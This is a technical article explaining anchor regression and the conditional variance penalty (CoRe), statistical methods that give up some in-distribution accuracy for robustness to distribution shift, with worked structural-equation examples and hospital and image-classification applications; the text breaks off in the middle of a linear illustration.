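# Anchor regression and conditional variance penalties: trading accuracy on familiar data for stability under distribution shift

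## Why the best-fitting predictor can fail on new data

Anchor regression and the conditional variance penalty (CoRe) are statistical methods for training predictors that will be used on data that differ from the training data. Ordinary training picks the predictor with the smallest average error on the training data. Both methods add a penalty for relying on relationships that look likely to change. The resulting predictors are usually somewhat less accurate on familiar data but make smaller errors when the data change. Statisticians at ETH Zurich and elsewhere developed the methods in the late 2010s out of work on causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

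Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they should do so in any hospital. They are also associated with higher mortality in hospital records, because clinicians prescribe them to severely ill patients, but the strength of this association depends on which patients receive them. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, use this contrast to explain which relationships a model can rely on in a new hospital. Suppose one hospital reserves vasopressors for patients close to collapse, and a model trained there predicts a high risk of death for anyone who receives them. If a second hospital gives them early, to patients who are only moderately ill, the model will overstate the risk there, even though the drugs work as before and the model fitted the first hospital's records correctly.

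A diagnostic model can fail in the same way if its predictions depend on prescribing habits. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) points out that such a model will systematically misclassify patients who take aspirin once those habits differ strongly. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that passes cross-validation at the hospital where it was built but fails at another, because a different measurement process has changed the relationship between vital signs and sepsis. Cross-validation could not have revealed this, since it tests a model on held-out cases from the same source. Failure can also depend on the direction of transfer. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way.

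Here, an *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one day or one laboratory batch. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2020) gives the examples of ten countries or successive blocks of time in an economic record, and stresses that the environments in the data are usually a small part of those that may occur later. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data on which a model is used. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new cases from the training distribution.

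A linear predictor estimates the outcome Y as Xb, where X contains the predictors and b their coefficients. Its expected squared error, E[(Y − Xb)²], is the average squared gap between outcome and prediction over a distribution. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the b that minimizes this average on the training data. With enough data, no other linear predictor has a smaller squared error in-distribution. OLS achieves this by using every correlation that reduces the error, including those that exist only because of a local prescribing policy.

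### Choosing which changes to guard against

A more cautious goal is to do well in the worst case. Let 𝓕 be a set of distributions that the predictor might meet. The robust goal is then

min over b of max over F in 𝓕 of E_F[(Y − Xb)²],

where E_F is the average under distribution F. For each candidate b, find the distribution in 𝓕 on which its error is largest. That largest error is its *worst-case risk*. Then choose the b whose worst-case risk is smallest.

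*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes the choice of 𝓕 as central to the framework. The formula reduces to OLS if 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, and no predictor can do well if 𝓕 contains every distribution. Some choices between these extremes lead to familiar methods. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which 𝓕 contains the distributions where independent measurement error of limited variance contaminates each predictor. An error of variance s in a predictor with coefficient b adds s·b² to the expected squared error, so the worst case is the training error plus a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients. Minimizing this sum is ridge regression, which most people learn as a remedy for small samples. A penalty on the training objective can therefore express an assumption about which shifts to expect.

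Another common choice is to include in 𝓕 every distribution within a small distance of the training distribution. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) note in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* that such a set suits adversarial examples, in which someone perturbs an input slightly to fool a classifier. It suits the hospital case less well, because a new prescribing policy may move the data a long way by any standard measure of distance and still leave most of the underlying mechanisms unchanged. For such changes, it makes more sense to define 𝓕 by what might happen to the system, which requires a model of how the variables affect one another.

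Training data alone cannot determine which predictor to use in a new environment. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) assume that the outcome, given certain predictors, keeps the same distribution in the environment where the model will be used. They call this assumption strong and untestable on the training data, and they believe that without an assumption of this kind, we can say nothing non-trivial about an unseen environment.

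### Structural equations and shift interventions

A linear structural equation sets a variable equal to a weighted sum of the variables that directly affect it, plus noise. Unlike an ordinary equation, it has a direction, so a change on the right-hand side changes the left, but not the other way around.

Picture three variables joined by arrows. One arrow runs from X to Y, and two more run from H, one to X and one to Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest reading X and Y as the activity of two genes and H as the activity of a third gene that regulates both and that nobody has measured. H is then a *hidden confounder*, an unmeasured variable that affects both the predictor and the outcome. Their worked example adds a variable A, which equals +1 or −1 with equal probability and can stand for two experimental batches:

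H = noise

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The noise terms are independent, with variance 1. The *causal coefficient* of X, which measures X's own effect on Y, is 1. OLS gives about 1.67, because the covariance of X and Y is 5 and the variance of X is 3. The OLS coefficient is larger because a high X is partly a sign of a high H, which also raises Y directly. The excess helps prediction as long as new batches resemble these two.

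When something outside the system adds v to X, the change spreads along the arrows from X. This is called a *shift intervention*. Y also rises by v, since it depends on X with coefficient 1, but H doesn't change. The OLS predictor raises its forecast by 1.67v, so it overshoots by two thirds of v on average. A shift leaves the arrow between H and X in place, whereas a more drastic intervention would cut it by setting X to a chosen value regardless of H. A shift is therefore a reasonable model of a batch effect or a recalibrated instrument. Within the training data, the batch variable A acts as a shift of size 1, up or down.

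Since H is unmeasured, an analyst cannot simply adjust for it. Econometricians instead use an *instrumental variable*, which affects X but is unrelated to H and influences Y only through X. In the example, A meets these conditions. The usual procedure is two-stage least squares, which Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, credit to Henri Theil in 1953. The first stage regresses X on A and keeps only the fitted values, which are the part of X that A explains and H does not affect. The second stage regresses Y on those fitted values. In the example, the averages of X and Y both rise from −1 to +1 between the batches, so the ratio of the changes is 1 and the procedure recovers the causal coefficient. Equivalently, the procedure seeks a coefficient that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated with the instrument. The conditions on an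 instrument are demanding, and if the batch also affected Y directly, the ratio would mix that effect with the effect of X. Even with a valid instrument, the estimate can have a larger mean squared error than OLS when the sample is small.

### What causal coefficients gain and what they cost

Causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk when 𝓕 contains arbitrarily strong interventions on the predictors and none on the outcome or the hidden confounder. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that, for linear predictors, these coefficients are the only solution, even with hidden confounders, if the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction. The set of all shift interventions on X satisfies this condition.

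The reason is visible in a decomposition of the error that Christiansen and colleagues use. Let c be the causal coefficient and u the part of Y that does not come from X, which in the example is 2H plus noise. The expected squared error of a coefficient b is

(c − b)² E[X²] + E[u²] + 2(c − b) E[uX].

A shift in X changes only E[X²]. If b equals c, the first and last terms vanish and the error stays at E[u²] (5 in the example) however large the shift. For any other b, the first term grows without bound as E[X²] grows.

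The cost comes from the last term. With confounding, E[uX] is not zero, and a well-chosen b can make the term negative. On the training data the OLS coefficient adds 1.33 through the first term and saves 2.67 through the last, so its error is 3.67 against 5 for the causal coefficient. Working the example through for larger shifts gives these expected squared errors:

| Amount added to X | OLS coefficient (1.67) | Causal coefficient (1) |
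|---|---|---|
| 1 up or down, as in training | 3.67 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 5 |

The causal coefficient predicts better only when the shift is more than twice the size of those in the training data. It therefore suits someone who expects shifts of 10, but someone who expects shifts of 1.5 would give up accuracy for protection they never need. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large.

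The same pattern appears outside linear regression. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) compares two models that predict a disease whose only cause among the measured variables is age. One uses age alone, so its performance does not depend on how often doctors order a laboratory test. The other also uses whether a doctor ordered the test and the result. The age-only model does better if testing rates drop substantially, but the fuller model remains better over a large range of smaller changes in testing policy.

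Causal coefficients also protect only against interventions on the predictors. If the shift in the gene example adds t to H instead, the error is 5 + 4t² with the causal coefficient and 3.67 + 1.78t² with OLS. OLS is better at every size of shift because its inflated coefficient captures part of the change in H through X.

### From Haavelmo to invariant causal prediction

Bühlmann traces the link between causes and stability to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that the relationship between an outcome and its causes persists when other parts of the system change. Economists came to call this property autonomy, and later writers on causality also call it modularity or invariance. For decades, researchers used knowledge of the causes to infer what would remain stable, but not the reverse.

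Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used stability to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several environments. For each subset of the predictors, it tests whether the outcome, given those predictors, has the same distribution in every environment, and it discards the subsets that fail. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout samples than in undisturbed ones, but the difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues took a second gene's activity into account. The method reports only the predictors that appear in every remaining subset. With a probability that the user sets in advance, such as 95 percent, all of these are direct causes of the outcome. This guarantee assumes that none of the environments involves an intervention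 on the outcome itself, and the main theory does not cover hidden confounders. The method can also be very cautious. When the environments differ little, many subsets pass the test and may have no predictor in common, in which case the method reports none.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applied the idea to prediction. They proved that a regression on an invariant subset of predictors has the smallest worst-case risk over all environments that preserve the invariance. The guarantee holds however much the remaining predictors change, but leaving those predictors out loses whatever accuracy they would have added on familiar data.

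Jakobsen and Peters describe OLS and the causal coefficients as the end points of a spectrum, each optimal for its own set of distributions. Coefficients in between can have lower error than both. For a shift of 1.8 in the gene example, the best coefficient is about 1.38, with an error of 4.24, compared with 4.66 for OLS and 5 for the causal coefficient. But an intermediate solution relies on a correct guess about the size and kind of shift. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor optimised for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions fall within that set, but can do worse if they do not.

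Anchor regression takes such an intermediate position by penalising prediction errors that vary with an observed variable like the batch A. The strength of the penalty determines how large a shift it guards against. CoRe, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen designed mainly for image classification, penalises differences between predictions for examples that share an outcome and show the same object. It therefore falls between ordinary training and a classifier that completely ignores changeable features such as lighting or image quality.

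## Anchor regression and its worst-case guarantee

In the gene example, the OLS prediction is too high on average in one batch and too low in the other. Anchor regression adds a penalty for such errors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2021) proved that the penalised training error equals the largest possible error under shifts up to a given size.

An *anchor* is an observed variable that marks or drives differences within the training data and that no other variable in the model influences. It can be a batch label, a date, a hospital or a numerical measurement, and an analyst can use several. A batch number qualifies if a technician assigned the samples to batches before anyone measured them, but a hospital ward doesn't if staff move patients there when their condition worsens. The anchor is needed only for training, since the finished predictor uses X alone.

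### Splitting the prediction error

Suppose all variables have mean zero, and write R = Y − Xb for the residual, the gap between outcome and prediction. Regress R on the anchor. Call the fitted part R_A and the remainder R_0, so that R = R_A + R_0. The two parts are uncorrelated, which means that the ordinary squared error is the sum E[R_0²] + E[R_A²]. OLS weights both parts equally. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

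E[R_0²] + γ E[R_A²].

This equals E[R²] + (γ − 1) E[R_A²], so for γ above 1 the method minimizes the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the part of the error that the anchor predicts.

If the anchor is a label such as a hospital's name, the analyst codes it as a set of 0/1 indicators. R_A is then each environment's *mean residual*, the average of its signed prediction errors. Suppose three hospitals of equal size have mean residuals of 2, −1 and −1. The average of their squares is 2, so γ = 5 adds 8 to the ordinary squared error. A predictor incurs no penalty if its errors average zero in every hospital, even if it is quite inaccurate for individual patients. If the anchor is numerical, the penalty applies to any linear trend in the residuals along the anchor.

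When environments differ greatly in size, the largest can dominate the average. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise weighting each environment equally in such cases.

### Computing the fit

Ordinary regression software can fit the model after a simple transformation of the predictors and the outcome. The transformation keeps each record's deviation from its environment's mean and multiplies the mean by √γ. With γ = 4, a hospital whose average blood pressure is 3 units above the overall average is 6 units above it in the transformed data. In matrix form, the transformed predictors are X + (√γ − 1)ΠX, where Π is the projection onto the columns of the anchor matrix, and the outcome changes in the same way. OLS on the transformed data minimizes the anchor objective, because the within-environment deviations and the environment means are orthogonal, which makes the sum of squared residuals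 equal to that objective.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed records as artificial data from a more strongly perturbed system. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 0, only differences within environments count. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor, or adjusting for it.
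- At γ = 1, the result is OLS.
- As γ goes to infinity, the mean residuals must vanish wherever this is possible, and the result is two-stage least squares.

In the gene example, the corresponding coefficients are 2, 1.67 and 1. Adjusting for the batch, which many analysts would do by habit, moves the estimate further from the causal value. The adjustment removes variation in X that is unrelated to the hidden gene H, so the remaining variation is more heavily confounded. Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, credits the statistician Vanessa Didelez with pointing out this danger, known as amplification bias.

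Econometricians had used the same formula for decades, but to estimate causal coefficients with less random error. In 1958 Henri Theil proposed the *k-class estimators*, which minimize (1 − κ) times the OLS loss plus κ times the two-stage least squares loss. Jakobsen and Peters show that a k-class estimator with κ below 1 is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.8 corresponds to γ = 5. Bühlmann notes that a fairly large but finite γ substantially reduces the variance of two-stage least squares, which can be infinite, and usually adds only a slight bias. The worst-case guarantee is a second reason to keep κ below 1, and it applies however large the sample is.

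### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The guarantee assumes a linear structural model. Let Z be the list of all variables apart from the anchor: the predictors X, the outcome Y and the hidden variables H. In the training data,

Z = BZ + ε + MA,

where the matrix B contains the strengths of the arrows among these variables, M contains the effects of the anchor on them, and the noise ε is independent of A. Feedback loops are permissible if the equations have a unique solution. In a future environment, B and the noise distribution stay the same, but a shift v takes the place of MA. In the gene example, the anchor acts only on X, so v is some amount t added to X.

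The set of shifts that γ protects against, C_γ, contains every v that satisfies

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds along every direction. For any list of weights w, (w·v)² is at most γ times the average of (w·MA)² in the training data, so no weighted combination of the variables may shift by more than √γ times its typical shift in training. The allowed shifts fill an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where the anchor moved the training data most. In the gene example, the condition is t² ≤ γ.

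Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues then states that for every b,

E[R_0²] + γ E[R_A²] = max over v in C_γ of E_v[(Y − Xb)²],

where the averages on the left are over the training distribution and E_v is the average under the shift v. The proof takes four steps.

1. *Solve the equations.* Under a shift v, Z = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + v), so every variable is a weighted sum of the entries of ε + v. The residual Y − Xb combines these variables linearly, which makes it a weighted sum too: R = w·(ε + v). The weights w depend on b and B but not on the shift.
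2. *Square and average.* The noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with v, so the cross term vanishes and E_v[R²] = E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
3. *Find both quantities in the training data.* In training, R = w·ε + w·MA. The noise is independent of the anchor, so the part that the anchor predicts is R_A = w·MA and the remainder is R_0 = w·ε. The noise term E[(w·ε)²] is therefore E[R_0²], whatever the future shift.
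4. *Find the worst shift.* By the definition of C_γ, (w·v)² is at most γ E[(w·MA)²], which is γ E[R_A²]. One shift reaches this bound. With Σ = M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, it is v = √γ Σw / √(wᵀΣw). (If wᵀΣw is zero, no shift in the set affects the residual and the penalty is zero as well.)

Adding the noise term and the largest shift term gives the theorem. The equality holds for every b, so the b that minimises the penalised training error also minimises the worst-case risk over C_γ.

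The left-hand side involves only X, Y and A, so an analyst doesn't need to estimate B or M or measure H. The theorem also holds for random shifts that are uncorrelated with the noise, if the average of vvᵀ stays within the same bound. It assumes that the system is linear, that nothing else in the system influences the anchor, and that the arrows and noise don't change. It therefore doesn't cover a change in the noise variance, for example. At any γ, C_γ also excludes shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved the training data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, examines a similar situation.

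### What protection costs in the gene example

Write d = b − 1 for the amount by which a coefficient exceeds the causal value. Under a shift of size t in X, the residual is −dt + (2 − d)H − d·(noise in X) + (noise in Y), and its expected square is

(t² + 2)d² − 4d + 5.

The training data correspond to t² = 1. The anchor objective replaces t² with γ and is smallest at d = 2/(2 + γ). The anchor coefficient is therefore 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which falls from 2 at γ = 0 towards 1 as γ grows.

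| | OLS (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of X | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Average overshoot in the batch with A = +1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Squared error, shifts as in training (t² = 1) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Squared error at t² = 5 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Squared error at t² = 16 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Choosing γ = 5 raises the error on familiar data by 0.43, or about 12 percent, but keeps the error at or below 4.43 for all shifts up to √5 (about 2.24) times the size of those in training. No other linear coefficient has a lower worst-case error over that range.

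Two coefficients with excesses d₁ and d₂ predict equally well when (t² + 2)(d₁ + d₂) = 4. Anchor regression with γ = 5 therefore predicts better than OLS once |t| exceeds about 1.48, and the causal coefficient predicts better than both once |t| exceeds about 3.46. When |t| is between about 2.24 and 3.46, anchor regression with γ = 5 still has the smallest error of the three, but a larger γ would do better.

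The training error also rises unevenly with γ. Moving from OLS to γ = 2 raises it by only 0.08 and lowers the error at t² = 5 by 0.69. Moving from γ = 2 to γ = 5 raises the training error by another 0.35 and lowers the error at t² = 5 by only another 0.32. OLS minimizes the training error, and the curve is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the coefficient raises the training error very little. The error under a large shift is not flat at the OLS coefficient, so the same change reduces it noticeably. In this example, a little protection can therefore be reasonable even for someone who thinks large shifts are improbable.

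OLS provides some protection because, by the theorem, it minimizes the worst-case error over shifts no larger than those in training. If the batches stopped differing (t = 0), the coefficient of 2 from partialling out would be best, with an error of 3, compared with 3.22 for OLS.

### Anchors that act on the outcome or on hidden variables

Unlike an instrumental variable, an anchor may act on the outcome Y and the hidden variables H as well as on the predictors X. The guarantee then covers shifts of the same kind as those the anchor causes in the training data, but larger. With one anchor, one predictor and one hidden variable, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 arrow diagrams that fit their model.

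Letting an anchor act on a hidden confounder extends the guarantee to shifts in that confounder, which causal coefficients do not protect against. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated such shifts, anchor regression with γ = 5 had a smaller error than the causal coefficient at every shift size. It was slightly worse than OLS and partialling out for small shifts and better than both for medium and large ones.

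A variant of the gene example shows the reason. Let the batch act on the unmeasured gene instead of on X:

H = A + noise

X = H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A shift of t in H raises X by t and Y by 3t, because H affects Y both directly and through X. The best coefficient for large shifts is therefore 3, although the causal coefficient is 1. Anchor regression gives 3 − 2/(2 + γ), which is 2.33 for OLS and 2.71 at γ = 5. The numbers in this variant happen to mirror those in the original, so OLS and anchor regression with γ = 5 have the same errors as in the table. The causal coefficient's error is again 5 + 4t², which is 9 on the training data and 69 at t² = 16.

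With such anchors, the estimated coefficient no longer approaches the causal coefficient as γ grows. Here it approaches 3, but the same data could have come from a system in which A is a valid instrument and the causal coefficient is 3, so no analysis of X, Y and A alone can distinguish the two cases. For this reason Bühlmann refers to a "diluted form of causality". Predictors with large coefficients at high γ help to explain the outcome in a stable way under many strong shifts, which often makes them more interesting than the predictors with the largest OLS coefficients. But changing one of them need not change the outcome by the amount its coefficient implies.

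The smallest worst-case risk can still be large. If the batch adds A to Y and affects nothing else, the anchor predicts the same part of the residual for every b. The penalty is then the same for every b, and large shifts in Y cause large errors whichever one the analyst chooses. The error stays bounded as shifts grow only if some b makes the residuals uncorrelated with every anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition and note that it is testable. It holds when there are no more anchors than predictors and the anchors move the predictors in enough different directions. With ten hospitals and four predictors, it usually fails unless the hospitals affect the outcome only through those predictors. When the condition holds and b gives residuals that average zero in every environment, shifts of the kind seen in training leave the whole distribution of errors unchanged.

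An analyst may have only a noisy measurement of the variable that drives the differences. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) shows that a single such proxy still gives a guarantee, but over a strictly smaller set of shifts. The analyst cannot tell from the data how much smaller the set is, because the amount of noise in the proxy is unknown. With two proxies, a modified estimator recovers the full guarantee.

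### A reading in terms of quantiles

The objective has another interpretation that does not require structural equations. Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, and consider the expected squared error for a given value of the anchor, E[R²|A]. It equals a constant, E[R_0²], plus the square of the mean residual at that value. The mean residual is itself Gaussian with variance E[R_A²], so its square is E[R_A²] times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The α-quantile of E[R²|A] is therefore

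E[R_0²] + γ E[R_A²], with γ equal to the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution.

Setting γ = 3.84 thus minimizes the 95 percent quantile, and setting γ = 2.71 minimizes the 90 percent quantile. OLS minimizes roughly the 68 percent quantile, and γ = 5 minimizes the 97.5 percent quantile.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for separate data sets, where each environment, including the future one, has its own random shift drawn from a common Gaussian distribution. With γ = 3.84, the objective is then the 95th percentile of the error across new environments. This is a weaker guarantee than a worst case over all shifts of a certain size, but it is probably closer to what someone using a model at a new hospital wants to know.

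The exact correspondence depends on the Gaussian assumption. In the gene example, the expected squared error is the same in both batches, so every quantile of it equals the training error, and OLS minimizes every quantile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore advise against setting γ from the chi-squared table in practice.

### Choosing γ

γ cannot be tuned in the usual way. Ordinary cross-validation estimates in-distribution error and would therefore favour values near 1, the OLS solution, when data are plentiful. Bühlmann wrote in 2020 that no fully satisfactory rule for choosing γ existed, and suggested two approaches.

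One way to choose γ is to use outside knowledge about future shifts. Since γ scales the square of the shift, someone who expects future batches to shift up to three times as far as the training batches would choose γ = 9. The other is to leave out each environment in turn, predict it from the rest, and choose the γ with the smallest worst-case error on the environments left out. This assumes that future environments fall within the range of those already observed. If all the training hospitals are academic centres, for example, the procedure can't estimate how far a rural clinic might differ.

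Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend a variant that targets a quantile of the error across environments instead of the maximum. The analyst picks a quantile, such as the 90th percentile, and repeatedly splits the data into training and held-out sets, keeping each environment entirely in one set. The analyst then chooses the γ that minimizes this quantile on the held-out environments, averaged over the splits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used this procedure on bicycle-rental records, with each day as an environment.

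PULSE, an estimator by Jakobsen and Peters, starts from OLS and raises the penalty until a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor. Equivalently, it picks the coefficients that predict best among those that pass the test. With little data or a weak anchor, the test has little power and the estimate stays close to OLS, which avoids the instability of two-stage least squares. If the anchor is a valid instrument, PULSE converges to the causal coefficient as the data accumulate. It is better suited to estimating that coefficient than to preparing for moderate shifts, because the preferred γ for such shifts does not depend on the sample size. Jakobsen and Peters's worst-case theorem also assumes that γ is fixed in advance, so it does not cover values chosen from the data.

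The choice of anchor matters at least as much as the choice of γ. A model that must hold up across locations needs an anchor that records location, and one that must hold up across laboratory batches needs an anchor that records the batch. Each additional anchor can widen the set of shifts in C_γ, but protecting against shifts that never occur reduces accuracy without any benefit. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* generalizes anchor regression to sets of shifts that the user specifies and that need not be centred on the training data. If every plausible change in patient age is upwards, for example, the set can exclude shifts towards a younger population, so the model does not lose accuracy by guarding against them.

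### Many predictors and small environments

The theorem is about the true training distribution, but an analyst has only a sample from it. When the predictors outnumber the records, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a lasso penalty. This penalty is a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it sets many of them to zero. The transformation described above still works, with the lasso in place of OLS.

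They bound how much this estimate loses compared with the best possible worst-case risk. Let p be the number of predictors, s the number with non-zero coefficients in the ideal solution, m the number of environments, and n_min the number of records in the smallest environment. For a fixed γ, the excess worst-case risk is at most of the order

s (log p + log m) / n_min.

The result assumes Gaussian noise, equal weights for the environments, and predictors that are not too strongly correlated. The corresponding bound for the ordinary lasso is s log p / n, where n is the total number of records. Adding thousands of predictors has little effect on the anchor regression bound because they enter only through a logarithm, but a small environment can have a large effect. With nineteen hospitals of 1,000 patients each and one of 50, the bound depends on the 50. The penalty requires an accurate mean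 residual from every environment, and when a small environment has the same weight as the others, its random error can strongly affect the fit. The actual loss may be much smaller than this upper bound.

The objective does not require a linear predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a nonlinear version by replacing Xb with any function from a chosen class. For large γ, this version also pushes each environment's mean residual towards zero. They conjecture that it behaves much like the linear version, but they have no equally simple description of the shifts it protects against.

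### When γ makes no difference

In some data sets, every value of γ gives the same coefficients, so there is no trade-off to make. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this *anchor stability* and show that if partialling out (γ = 0) and the limit of large γ give the same coefficients, so does every value in between. If the projectability condition also holds, the expected error stays the same under shifts of any size in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and OLS on the shifted data would return the same coefficients.

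The 2019 preprint concluded that, under additional assumptions, anchor-stable coefficients are causal effects and no hidden variable confounds them. The abstract of the published version makes the narrower claim that the OLS parameters are invariant under certain distributional changes.

Another variant of the gene example illustrates the difference. Let the batch act equally on X and on the hidden gene:

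H = A + noise

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Within each batch, the slope of Y on X is 2. Between the batches, the mean of X changes by 4 and the mean of Y by 8, so the slope is again 2. Every γ therefore gives a coefficient of 2, which predicts equally well however far apart later batches are. The causal coefficient is still 1, and the hidden gene confounds the relationship as strongly as before. If someone shifted X alone by v, Y would rise by v and the prediction by 2v.

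The preprint rules this case out by assuming that effects never cancel exactly. In a finite sample, however, an analyst cannot distinguish exact from approximate cancellation. Agreement across all values of γ is therefore good evidence that a predictor will hold up under larger shifts of the kind already in the data, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone changed X on its own.

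## The conditional variance penalty and its guarantee

Anchor regression needs a variable that records where each training example came from. Collections of photographs often lack one because nobody noted the camera, the lighting or how the pictures were chosen. They may still record that two pictures show the same person, and CoRe, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen published in *Machine Learning* in 2021, uses this information. CoRe penalizes a classifier for giving two photographs of one person different scores when the correct answer is the same for both, because the difference must come from something else, such as the lighting.

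### Core and style features

The features in this method are the underlying factors that produce an image, such as a person's height, posture or the sharpness of the picture, rather than its pixels. Given the outcome, the distribution of *core features* stays fixed, while that of *style features* may change. Nobody measures either kind directly, and the same feature can belong to either group. Grey is a core feature of elephants for someone who expects only natural elephants, but a style feature for someone who also wants to recognize painted ones.

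Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen assume that images arise as follows:

outcome = a function of the environment and noise

ID = a function of the outcome and noise

core = a function of the outcome and the ID

style = a function of the outcome, the ID and noise, plus Δ

image = a function of core and style

The ID identifies the object in the image. Δ is a shift intervention on the style features, and its distribution may differ between environments. The environment is unobserved. For example, if children mostly appear in photographs from playgrounds and adults in those from offices, posture becomes a clue to age even if the data set doesn't record location.

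The arrows run from the outcome to the image, so the classifier has to infer a cause from its effects. This direction is right when the outcome is a fact about the object, as when someone photographs a known elephant. If a person looks at an existing image and attaches a label, the image influences the label instead. When the outcome causes the image, the causal coefficients discussed earlier are all zero, because no pixel causes the outcome, and so they are useless for prediction. A predictor that had to withstand arbitrary changes to every pixel could not use the image. CoRe therefore aims to withstand only changes in style.

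### Comparing examples of the same object

An ID group contains training examples that share an outcome and an object. When the task is to detect glasses, photos of the same person with and without glasses belong to separate groups, because their predictions should differ. Examples in a group share their core features, so under the model any difference between their predictions comes from style.

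CoRe computes the conditional variance within each ID group rather than comparing environments, so it needs no environment labels. The pictures in a group can all come from one environment, as long as their style varies. Bühlmann, by contrast, starts from data whose environments are known.

The objective is

average loss + λ Ĉ,

where Ĉ is the CoRe penalty and λ its weight. Let m be the number of groups, n_j the number of examples in group j, and f(x) the prediction for image x. The usual penalty is

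Ĉ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_{i in group j} (f(x_i) − f̄_j)²,

where f̄_j is the mean prediction in group j. In classification, f is normally the *logit*, the score that the classifier converts into a probability. A pair of photographs with logits 3 and 1 has mean 2 and contributes a variance of 1. An image without an ID forms a group of one and contributes zero. With λ = 0, or with no groups of two or more, the method reduces to the pooled estimator, which trains on all examples and ignores the grouping.

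Only a small fraction of the images need IDs, but the scale of λ depends on that fraction because m includes the single images too. In a set of 20,000 images that includes 500 pairs, m is 19,500, so the penalty divides the average variance within the pairs by 39. Dividing by n_j also halves the expected variance of a pair relative to the usual unbiased estimate. A value of λ that works well on one data set may therefore be much too small for another.

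Having few groups also complicates the optimization. Neural networks train on small random batches, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen keep the members of a group together when they shuffle the data. With batches of 120 images and few groups, many batches contain no group, so the penalty has no effect on those steps.

The penalty has four variants, which use either the variance or the standard deviation of either the predictions or the losses. Penalties on the predictions and on the losses can behave differently on images that the classifier already gets right with confidence. For example, logits of 8 and 12 for the correct class have a variance of 4, but both losses are close to zero, so a penalty on the losses is also close to zero. In a small test on face photographs, the four variants had error rates between 15.1 and 15.6 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the pooled estimator. The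 differences among the four were not statistically significant.

### Why a ridge penalty is not enough

The total variance of the predictions splits into two parts:

Var(f) = E[Var(f | Y, ID)] + Var(E[f | Y, ID]).

The first part is the variation within groups, which CoRe penalizes. The second is the variation between groups, which includes the differences between outcomes that a classifier is meant to detect.

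A ridge penalty, the sum of squared weights, does not distinguish between within-group and between-group variance. If it halves every weight of a linear predictor, both variances fall to a quarter of their former size and their ratio stays the same. On face photographs, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found that stronger CoRe penalties lowered the ratio of within-group to between-group variance, while stronger ridge penalties reduced both variances without lowering the ratio.

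Conditioning on the ID as well as the outcome matters because the variance among all images with the same outcome includes differences between people, and penalizing those differences also discourages the use of core features. In a test of gender classification, neither penalizing the variance given the outcome alone nor penalizing the total variance improved on the pooled estimator once a misleading association had reversed.

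### A linear illustration

The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. The outcome Y has mean zero and variance 1, and there are two predictors:

core feature = Y + U

style feature = Y + S

U is fixed for each object and has variance 1. S varies between examples of the same object and has variance 0.25. All three variables are independent and have mean zero. On the training data, the style feature is the more accurate predictor of Y because it has less noise.

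For a linear predictor Xb, the variance within a group is bᵀ Var(X | Y, ID) b. Write W for the average of this covariance matrix over groups. With squared error, the objective is then

E[(Y − Xb)²] + λ bᵀWb.

Setting its derivative to zero gives (E[XᵀX] + λW) b = E[XᵀY], and hence

b = (E[XᵀX] + λW)⁻¹ E[XᵀY].

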